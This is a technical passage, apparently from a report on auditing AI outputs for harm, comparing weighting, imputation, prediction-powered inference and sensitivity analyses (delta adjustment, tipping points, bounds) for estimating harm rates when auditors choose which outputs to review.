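Sampling risky items too heavily makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and raised the risk score to different powers before sampling 10,000 of them. A power of 1 gave an interval about 46% narrower than a power of 0, which ignores the score. A power of 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. With a power of 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with a power of 1.

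For example, suppose a company draws 2,000 outputs from a log of one million with probabilities proportional to a risk score that averages 0.01, and one of them is harmful but has a score of only 0.0001. That output counts as 50,000 outputs and adds five percentage points to the estimated harm rate. The estimate is right on average over repeated audits, but such draws are so rare that nearly every audit misses outputs like this one and gives an estimate that is slightly too low. With a minimum score of 0.001, no single output would count as more than about 5,500.

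Pinterest tracks this problem with Kish's effective sample size, (Σaᵢ)²/Σaᵢ², where aᵢ is the number of views (or, in a harm audit, outputs) that each sampled item represents. It falls when a few items carry most of the weight. It can be misleading for rare harms because it does not depend on where the harm occurs. In the running example, the 2,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 1,040, but the audit is as precise as a random sample of about 6,600. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations in the sample.

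Weighting still works well when the judge gets worse over time. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk scores less accurate, the intervals became 27% to 63% wider, but the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

### Comparisons on registers and simulated data

Imputation can be more reliable than weighting. *How to Obtain Valid Inference under Unit Nonresponse?* (2017), a simulation study from Utrecht University, compared weighting with two kinds of imputation for surveys linked to registers, in which some people hadn't responded at all. Sample imputation fills in answers for the nonrespondents, and mass imputation fills them in for the whole register. Both had better coverage than weighting in every scenario. The study also recommends imputation because it can use many register variables and can produce values outside the range that respondents reported.

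In *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns*, Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result for imputation. They simulated 500 datasets of 5,000 records, with different values missing from different records, and estimated three regression coefficients. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value.

| Method | First coefficient | Second | Third |
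|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records, unweighted | 56% | 84% | 95% |
| Complete records, weighted | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Multiple imputation | 94% | 94% | 54% |
| PPI++ | 69% | 90% | 96% |

The team suspects that the imputation model was wrong, because it was a linear regression and the simulated variables had curved relationships. More flexible imputation models, including random forests, didn't restore the coverage. Weighting had an advantage because the team gave it the correct form of the model that predicts which values are missing. But a company that draws its own audit sample has that advantage too, because it sets the selection probabilities itself.

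Real data with known answers are rarer. Härkänen, Kaikkonen and colleagues (2014), in *Inverse probability weighting and doubly robust methods*, sent a health questionnaire to about 31,000 Finns. They used registers to find out which of these people, including those who didn't reply, were entitled to reimbursed medication for a chronic disease. The true share among men was 29.6%, but the estimate from respondents' answers, adjusted only for the sampling design, was 38.3%. Older men were much more likely to reply than young men, and presumably had more chronic disease.

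Weighting by age, sex, education, marital status, language and area reduced the typical error for any chronic disease from 4.36 percentage points to 1.19. The doubly robust method did slightly worse, at 1.75. For individual diseases, all three approaches did about equally well. The doubly robust method is right if either of its two models is right, but that doesn't guarantee a smaller error when both are only roughly right.

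The same survey asked people whether they had voted in the 2008 local elections. In the national sample, 78.2% said yes. Weighting lowered this to 72.9%, but official turnout was 61.3%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from people who hadn't voted but said they had. The team estimated that a survey with full participation would have found 70.7%, so weighting removed about 70% of the error due to nonresponse and none of the error due to wrong answers. They also concluded that if people's health itself affects whether they reply, methods that rely mainly on social and demographic records can't correct the resulting bias.

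### Where imputation has the advantage

Weighting is awkward when reviewers label several categories of harm and leave some labels blank. With five labels per output, there are up to 32 patterns of blank and completed labels. Keeping only complete reviews discards the labels in partial ones, while using every pattern requires estimating a separate probability for each. Imputation by chained equations can use a label for hate to help fill in a missing label for harassment, and it needs no separate weights for the patterns.

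Standard PPI needs a prediction for every output, so missing recorded variables cause problems. For example, a judge might time out on very long conversations, or an account might have no age band. An imputation model can fill in those values along with the harm labels, and the interval then includes the extra uncertainty.

A completed log also lets people count harmful outputs by product, week or country without knowing how the auditors drew the sample, as long as those variables were in the imputation model. Weighting can serve several analyses too. For example, Pinterest calculates rates by country and by part of the site from one daily sample. But a weighted estimate for a small group uses only that group's labels, so if a rare language had 20 labels, all harmless, its estimated harm rate would be zero. Imputation can draw on labels from other groups, which is better only if those groups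 are similar.

### Hybrid methods

*Imputation-Powered Inference* (Zhao and Candès, 2025) combines imputation for blank items with PPI's correction. The method first uses any prediction model to fill the gaps in the incomplete records. It then hides the same items in the complete records, fills them in with the same model and measures the error. It uses that error to correct the results from the incomplete records, separately for each pattern of missing items.

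A test on American census data estimated how income relates to schooling, using 2,000 complete records and many more incomplete ones. When the filled-in values were treated as real, the nominal 90% intervals contained the right value less than 20% of the time. With the correction, they contained it about 90% of the time. Tuning how much each pattern of missing values contributed made the intervals as narrow as those from about four times as many complete records.

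The method assumes MCAR. Under a weaker condition it can still give a valid answer, but only for records like the complete ones. In the running example, that would be the 15% harm rate of the audited outputs, which is not what the company wants to know. Zhao and Candès provide a test that compares the model's average predictions for complete and incomplete records. It would detect that the judge flagged half of the audited outputs and only 1.9% of the others, but it would miss auditors favouring harmful outputs within the flagged and unflagged groups.

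Chen, McCormick and colleagues developed a version for data that are missing at random (MAR), which weights each pattern by its estimated probability. In the simulation above, its coverage was between 94% and 95% for all three coefficients, and its intervals were at least 40% narrower than those from weighted complete records. The simulated predictions were unusually accurate because they were the true values with a little noise and bias added. The gain was smaller on real health data from 294,347 Americans, where the variance of the main estimate fell by about 23%. The team also had to drop 13,371 people whose pattern of missing values was too rare.

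*M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) describes another hybrid, in which auditors label outputs in several waves and use the earlier labels to decide which outputs to favour in the next wave. An output first selected in the second wave gets a weight of 1/[(1 − π₁)π₂], where π₁ and π₂ are its chances of selection in the first and second waves. The final estimate averages the waves in proportions fixed beforehand. The selection probabilities can depend on earlier labels because the analyst knows these probabilities and they never reach zero.

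In simulations based on housing, forest, protein and maize data, with 500 to 5,000 labels each, this was as effective as using up to about 1.8 times as many labels chosen uniformly at random. The nominal 90% intervals contained the right value about 90% of the time. Six waves were sometimes modestly better than two, and 26 brought no further gain.

The gains may not carry over to rare harms. Suppose the first wave in the running example had 250 outputs from each group. In 78% of such audits, the first wave would include no harmful unflagged outputs, and a rule that favours groups where the judge has made mistakes would then send nearly all the remaining labels to the flagged group. But most of the uncertainty is in the unflagged group, which would get about 1,540 of the 2,000 total labels under the most precise split.

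## Audit designs and sensitivity analyses for when the assumption fails

When auditors choose outputs for reasons the log doesn't record, imputation, weighting and prediction-powered inference all give the wrong harm rate. A company can avoid this by drawing part of the audit at random. Otherwise, it can calculate how much the estimate would change if the unaudited outputs were more or less harmful than the audited ones.

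### A random draw that auditors cannot alter

Auditors should be free to look for harm, because that is how a company discovers new kinds of it. But they shouldn't choose every output they audit. The company can reserve part of the audit for outputs that a computer selects at random, with probabilities set beforehand. Auditors have to account for every output selected this way, and can't replace an unpleasant or unreadable one with another.

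The company should record each output's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because it may not be able to work this out later, for example if the chance depended on scores from a judge it has since updated. Every output should have a nonzero chance, which a small minimum like Pinterest's sampling floor ensures. Mixing the random outputs with the auditors' own picks before sending them to reviewers also helps reviewers apply the same standard to both.

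If the log records which outputs the auditors picked, the estimate can still use those labels, but each label should represent only its own output. Suppose auditors pick 1,000 of the 20,000 flagged outputs in the running example. They are twice as likely to pick a harmful output as a harmless one, so they find 462 harmful ones. The other 19,000 contain 5,538 harmful outputs (29.1%), and the randomly drawn outputs that the auditors hadn't picked will show about that rate. Adding the 462 to the estimate for the other 19,000 gives about 6,000, the correct total. Applying the 46% harm rate among the auditors' picks to all 20,000 would give about 9,200.

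Comparing the picks with the random draw also shows how strongly the auditors favoured harmful outputs. Since the odds of harm among their picks are the selection ratio times the true odds, the company can estimate the ratio by dividing one set of odds by the other:

λ ≈ (odds of harm among the picks) / (odds of harm in the random draw).

It should do this separately for flagged and unflagged outputs. If 24 of 80 randomly sampled flagged outputs were harmful, the estimated ratio among flagged outputs would be 2, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 3.3.

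The table shows how many labels a company needs for an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level when the true ratio is 2.

| Group | Harmful, random draw | Harmful, auditors' picks | Picks | Random labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30% | 46% | 1,000 | About 80 |
| Unflagged | 0.1% | 0.2% | 24,000 | About 24,000 |

If the auditors pick only 1,000 outputs from the unflagged group, no random draw would be large enough to detect the bias in their picks reliably. They would find about two harmful outputs, compared with one under unbiased selection. Even a company that knew the true rate exactly would detect this difference in only about one audit in seven.

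A ratio of 2 among unflagged outputs raises the estimated harm rate by about 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.32 points for the same ratio among flagged outputs. Larger ratios are easier to detect. With 1,000 picks and 1,000 random labels from the unflagged group, a ratio of 10 would produce a significant difference in about three audits out of four. For smaller ratios, the company is better off estimating the unflagged group's harm rate from the random draw than trying to measure the bias. Each pick's label would then count only for that output.

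### Following up the unreviewed

Some outputs in the random draw will come back without a label, and the company should record why. The end of a conversation's normal storage period probably has little to do with harm, unlike a deletion by the user or a reviewer's distress. The company should also record when each label arrived, because a rising harm rate among late labels suggests that the outputs still unlabelled are harmful more often.

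The company can then draw a random subsample of the unreviewed outputs and pursue these until nearly all of them have labels, using a second reviewer, a translator or special permission. Suppose reviewers label 800 of the 1,000 flagged outputs selected and find 208 harmful (26%). The company picks 50 of the other 200 at random and gives them to senior reviewers, who find 23 harmful (46%). The estimate for the flagged group is

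0.8 × 26% + 0.2 × 46% = 30%.

Assuming the labels were missing at random (MAR) would have given 26%. The follow-up estimate has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if all 1,000 outputs had labels.

Karvanen, Tolonen and colleagues (2016), in *Selection bias was reduced by recontacting nonparticipants*, tried something similar with people. A 2007 health survey had invited 10,000 Finns aged 25 to 74 to an examination, and 3,745 didn't take part. The survey team recontacted them with a questionnaire, which 473 (13%) returned. Karvanen and colleagues then imputed the answers of those who still hadn't responded in two ways. One assumed MAR and used everyone who had answered. The other used only the 473, assuming they resembled the remaining nonrespondents of the same age, sex and region.

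Finnish registers recorded deaths and hospital visits over the next five years for everyone invited. The team could therefore run a test in which they treated these outcomes as unknown for people who had not responded and imputed them as well.

| | Daily smokers | Heavy drinkers | Deaths per 1,000 | Hospital visits per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21.8% | 5.2% | 22.1 | 1,052 |
| Recontact respondents | 33.4% | 6.4% | 55.1 | 1,357 |
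| Imputed, assuming MAR | 23.4% | 5.5% | 23.6 | 1,027 |
| Imputed from recontact respondents | 27.1% | 6.8% | 39.8 | 1,303 |
| Registers, everyone invited | – | – | 33.0 | 1,157 |

The follow-up raised the estimate for smoking by more than three times as much as ordinary imputation did. The death counts suggest that this was an improvement, although the increase may have been too large. Ordinary imputation missed more than a quarter of the deaths, while imputation from the recontact respondents gave about a fifth too many. The second method also overestimated hospital visits, by at least as much as ordinary imputation underestimated them. Karvanen and colleagues write that the second method's intervals contained the true figures, but their interval for hospital visits, 1,175 to 1,431, is entirely above the true figure of 1,157.

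The assumption that the 473 resembled the silent group has some support. Among nonparticipants, those who answered the second letter were about as likely to die as those who didn't, after adjusting for age and sex. But only 34 of the 473 died, so their odds of death could have been anywhere from about 40% lower to 45% higher than the silent group's. Karvanen and colleagues also cite a study of very old people in Leiden, in which nonparticipants who answered a recontact differed in health from those who didn't.

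A company can get a much better response rate than 13%, because if one reviewer won't read an output, another can. Getting labels for 45 of 50 randomly chosen outputs is better than sending all 200 out again and accepting whichever 50 labels come back first. Follow-up can't recover deleted texts, so the company has to make an assumption about those.

### Pattern-mixture and selection models

Statisticians have two main ways to write down an assumption about data that are missing not at random (MNAR). A pattern-mixture model describes how harmful the audited and unaudited outputs are:

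P(Y, R | X) = P(Y | R, X) × P(R | X).

A selection model describes how likely harmful and harmless outputs are to be audited:

P(Y, R | X) = P(R | Y, X) × P(Y | X).

The two formulas split the same probability in different ways, so any assumption in one form implies an assumption in the other. Which one to use depends on what the company knows. Auditors may find it easier to describe how they choose outputs, while an analyst can put a statement about the unaudited outputs directly into the imputation model.

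In *Multiple Imputation for Nonignorable Item Nonresponse in Complex Surveys Using Auxiliary Margins*, Akande and Reiter (2020) count the unknowns in a case like the running example. Seven numbers describe the whole log, and the company can calculate five of them: the share of outputs audited, the share flagged among audited and among unaudited outputs, and the harm rates of the audited flagged and audited unflagged outputs. MAR and MNAR models both have to assume the other two, which are the harm rates of the unaudited flagged and unaudited unflagged outputs. MAR sets each equal to the matching audited rate, and an MNAR model sets them some other way.

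Researchers use such models fairly often when people refuse HIV tests. *Analytical methods used in estimating the prevalence of HIV/AIDS* reviewed 24 studies based on surveys with missing data. All 24 relied mainly on the complete records, 11 also used multiple imputation, and nine used a Heckman selection model. Only one calculated upper and lower bounds.

### Delta adjustment

The simplest pattern-mixture model is delta adjustment, which Leacy, Floyd and colleagues (2017) explain in *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation*. The analyst fits the imputation model to the audited outputs as usual, then adds a fixed number δ to the log odds of harm for every unaudited output:

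log odds of harm = (value from the fitted model) + δ(1 − R).

This multiplies the odds of harm among unaudited outputs by e^δ. The rest of the imputation procedure stays the same. In the running example, the results are:

| Odds of harm if unaudited, relative to audited | Unaudited flagged outputs | Unaudited unflagged outputs | Harm rate of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 7.9% | 0.02% | 0.20% |
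| Half | 17.6% | 0.05% | 0.41% |
| Equal (MAR) | 30% | 0.10% | 0.70% |
| Double | 46.2% | 0.20% | 1.10% |
| Five times | 68.2% | 0.50% | 1.81% |

Halving the odds is almost the same as assuming a selection ratio of 2, because the unaudited outputs are nearly the whole log. The multiplier should therefore be below 1 if auditors went looking for harm and above 1 if they avoided the worst outputs.

Leacy and colleagues applied the method to a Zambian survey in which 31.8% of participants had no HIV test result. People who know they have HIV may be more likely to refuse a test, so MAR was doubtful. The estimated prevalence was 18.1% under MAR. Multiplying the odds of infection by five for everyone without a result raised the estimate to 24.9%. The multiplier can also vary between outputs.

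But the survey had also asked people about earlier tests. Those who said they were HIV-positive had little reason to hide their status, so Leacy and colleagues left their odds unchanged. They applied the largest multipliers to people who said they were negative or wouldn't disclose their last result. Using a multiplier of five for only those two groups gave an estimate of 21.3%, so accounting for who had a reason to refuse removed about half of the increase.

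An audit with a random draw allows an even sharper distinction. Outputs that the computer never selected need no adjustment, since chance alone left them out. The adjustment applies only to selected outputs that didn't get a label. If 10 of the 1,000 unflagged outputs selected had no label, multiplying their odds of harm by ten would raise the estimated harm rate only from 0.698% to about 0.707%. (That would still be too low if one of the ten really was harmful, which is a reason to follow them up.)

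Leacy and colleagues warn against combining delta adjustment with chained equations, because the combination lacks a strong theoretical basis. An audit with several labels per output should therefore adjust one label at a time.

### Finding where a conclusion fails

Often a company doesn't need the exact harm rate, only to know whether it is below some limit. It can then search for the multiplier at which the conclusion changes, which statisticians call a tipping point. In the running example, the estimate reaches 1% when the odds of harm among unaudited outputs are:

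- 1.7 times those among audited outputs, in both groups
- 2.0 times, if only the flagged outputs differ
- 4.1 times, if only the unflagged outputs differ.

The company then has to judge whether such a difference is plausible. Before the auditors see any results, the company could ask them to imagine 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs with the same judge score, and to say how many of each they would have opened. If they say 40 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones, the selection ratio is about 2 and the multiplier is about a half. The harm rate would then be around 0.4%, and a multiplier of 1.7 would be very hard to believe. If the auditors instead admitted to skipping distressing conversations, that would suggest a multiplier above 1.

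Their answers could be wrong, since people may not know why they opened one transcript rather than another. A company that ran reserved random draws in earlier months can check the answers against the selection ratios it measured then. Leacy and colleagues had comparable data from a study in Malawi, on which they partly based their multipliers. The study had offered people HIV tests in three successive years, so it showed how often people with each earlier result refused the next test.

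These tipping points are for the best estimate. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is about 1.14% even under MAR, so the audit can't support a confident claim that the harm rate is below 1%, however the auditors chose which outputs to review. A claim that the rate is below 1.5% holds under MAR, but would fail if the odds of harm among unaudited outputs were about 1.4 times as high as MAR implies.

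### Bounds without assumptions

At the other extreme, a company could assume nothing about the unaudited outputs. In the running example, the harm rate could then be anywhere from 0.03% to 99.83%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of outputs without labels. In the Zambian survey, where 31.8% of the results were missing, the bounds were 11.7% and 43.5%. In a log of a million outputs, each new label narrows the gap by 0.0001 percentage points, so the company would have to label 990,000 outputs to reduce it to one point.

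These bounds are wide because they allow for absurd possibilities, such as auditors picking nearly all the harmless outputs in the log. A weak assumption can rule most of these out. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) applies this approach to the early months of COVID-19, when health services tested few people and mostly those with symptoms. Stoye assumed only that infected people were at least as likely to get a test as uninfected people, and that tests caught between 70% and 95% of infections. These assumptions were enough to show that by mid-April 2020 the share of infected Italians who died was well above the figure for influenza, which some commentators had doubted.

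The same reasoning works for an audit. If the company knows only that its auditors favoured harmful outputs, or at least didn't avoid them, in both groups, the upper bound falls from 99.83% to 0.70%. If it also believes that they favoured harmful outputs by a factor of no more than five, the harm rate is between 0.20% and 0.70%. (These bounds leave out sampling error, which matters a great deal for the unflagged group.)

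Knowing the direction helps much less if auditors avoided harmful outputs. The harm rate is then at least 0.70%, but the upper bound stays at 99.83%. For a company that wants a useful upper bound on its harm rate, auditors who skip harmful outputs are therefore a bigger problem than auditors who seek them out.

Worst-case assumptions are more useful for checking whether missing data could reverse a comparison. Kher, Lee and Hardin (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Missingness in Traffic Stop Data*, studied American police records in which officers often leave the driver's race blank. A common test for discrimination compares how often searches of Black and white drivers find contraband, on the theory that a lower rate for Black drivers means officers search them on weaker evidence. In Belmont County, Ohio, the rate was 20.9% for Black drivers and 14.2% for white drivers. But 647 searches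 had no recorded race, and only four of those found contraband. Depending on those drivers' races, the rate for Black drivers could be anywhere from 11.6 percentage points higher than the rate for white drivers to 9.1 points lower.

The sign of the difference could change in 71 of the 87 Ohio counties with missing data, so the complete records can't establish it in most counties. Kher and colleagues also take their results as evidence of more discrimination against Black drivers than the complete records suggest. That conclusion is too strong, because they counted every way of assigning the missing drivers without considering how likely each one was. A company comparing harm rates between two languages could run the same check on reviewed outputs with no recorded language.

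### Totals known from outside the audit

A company can sometimes work out the shift from another source instead of guessing it. Akande and Reiter describe a survey where 70% of the respondents who state their sex are women, while the population is half men. The people who left the question blank must be mostly men, so an imputation should fill in "male" more often than it appears among the completed answers.

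Pham, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) turn this into a form of delta adjustment in *Population‐calibrated multiple imputation for a binary/categorical covariate in categorical regression models*. If a share r of the records have a value, the share of "yes" among the missing values must be

(population share − r × share among recorded values) / (1 − r).

The analyst then finds the δ that makes the imputation model's average prediction for the missing records equal this number. If a company knew that the running example's log contained 10,000 harmful outputs, the multiplier would have to be 1.7, provided it was the same for flagged and unflagged outputs.

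Pham and colleagues used the method on the records of 404,318 London patients, 23.4% of whom had no recorded ethnicity. Ordinary imputation gave a higher share of white patients than the census found in London's population. The calibrated version matched the census and reduced the estimated differences in diabetes between ethnic groups. Calibration relies on the patients having the same ethnic mix as the city, which the team assumed.

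Akande and Reiter tested a selection model that uses such a total. They simulated ten populations of 50,000, drew a sample of 5,000 from each, and deleted about 30% of the values of a yes-or-no variable in a strongly MNAR way. The true number of "yes" values averaged 25,026.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation assuming MAR | 30,579 | 670 |
| MNAR model, total not supplied | 28,222 | 2,789 |
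| MNAR model, total supplied | 25,019 | 718 |

The second row shows an MNAR model fitted without outside information. The estimate is still too high, and its standard error is about four times as large, because the data contain almost no information about the selection and the model has to rely on its prior. The model in the third row was given the total, so it was bound to reproduce it. Better evidence for the model is that it also recovered how strongly the missing values depended on the answer, with an estimate of −1.15 against a true coefficient of −1.10.

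Yang and Reiter (2024), in *Imputation of Nonignorable Missing Data in Surveys Using Auxiliary Margins*, extended the approach to people who don't answer a survey at all. In 500 simulated samples, they supplied the totals for two variables and estimated four others as well. Without the totals, the estimates for the first two were off by about 21%, and the 95% intervals never contained the true values. With the totals, the errors were below 0.1%. For one of the variables whose total they hadn't supplied, the error fell from 6.8% to almost nothing, and the share of intervals containing the true value rose from 42% to 100%. (The intervals were wider than necessary, because Rubin's rules don't take account of the known totals.)

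The simulations favoured the method because their data followed its main assumption. A single total can identify only a single shift, so Yang and Reiter assume that nonresponse shifts the odds equally in every group. If auditors were much more likely to select harmful outputs than harmless ones in English, but equally likely to select either in other languages, the method would still estimate the wrong rate for each language, even with a correct total for the whole log.

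They also tried the method on voter turnout in North Carolina in 2018, which was officially 49%. Ordinary imputation for survey participants gave 56.1%, and the new method gave 49.3%. However, the method attributes the whole difference to people who didn't respond, when some of it may come from false claims to have voted, as in the Finnish survey. An outside total for harm could mislead in the same way if its source's definition of harm differed from the auditors'.

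A more basic difficulty in a harm audit is that the total needed to identify the shift is the number of harmful outputs, which the company is trying to estimate. If the company already knew that number, it would need imputation only to break the total down by language or product.

Some substitutes for a known total of harmful outputs are available, but most are weaker. User reports and thumbs-down ratings cover the whole log, so the imputation model can already use them, and their totals don't show how many outputs are harmful. Confirmed complaints and legal cases give a minimum number of harmful outputs, which can rule out some low multipliers. A random audit from an earlier month gives a usable total if the system and its users haven't changed much since. The company should then draw a new value of that total for each imputation to reflect the uncertainty in it. When Pham and colleagues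 took the population share from an outside sample of only 1,000, the standard errors rose markedly.

A company could also plant test conversations in the auditors' queue, some harmful and some harmless, and count how many of each the auditors choose to label. This would measure the selection ratio directly if the planted conversations were realistic enough for auditors to treat them like the others.

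### Is the choice of shift arbitrary?

One complaint about delta adjustment is that an analyst can get almost any answer by choosing the right δ. Pham and colleagues say that analysts often choose the value of δ arbitrarily. A company that wanted a low harm rate could report a multiplier of a half and justify it by saying that its auditors were eager to find harm.

But an analyst who assumes MAR has also chosen a value, zero, usually with less justification. A range of values at least lets readers see how much the estimate depends on the choice. They can also reject values with impossible consequences, such as the heaviest drinking that Mcminn and colleagues assumed for some nonparticipants. To avoid picking a convenient range, a company can fix the range before the audit and publish the tipping point with the estimate.

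Leacy and colleagues also mention giving δ a probability distribution and reporting a single interval that includes the uncertainty about δ. Suppose the company thinks the multiplier is centred on 1 and has a 95% chance of lying between 0.5 and 2, with the same value for flagged and unflagged outputs. The standard error of the harm rate in the running example would then roughly double, from 0.10 to 0.20 percentage points. Labelling more outputs chosen in the same way would reduce only the original 0.10.

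The complaint is most justified for the unflagged outputs. Auditors have seen one harmful output in a thousand in that group, and they probably can't know whether the outputs they didn't audit were twice or half as likely to be harmful as the ones they did. There is little need to argue about δ for the flagged outputs, because 80 random labels would estimate that group's harm rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. That contributes about 0.10 percentage points to the standard error for the whole log, less than a third of the error that a selection ratio of 2 would cause.
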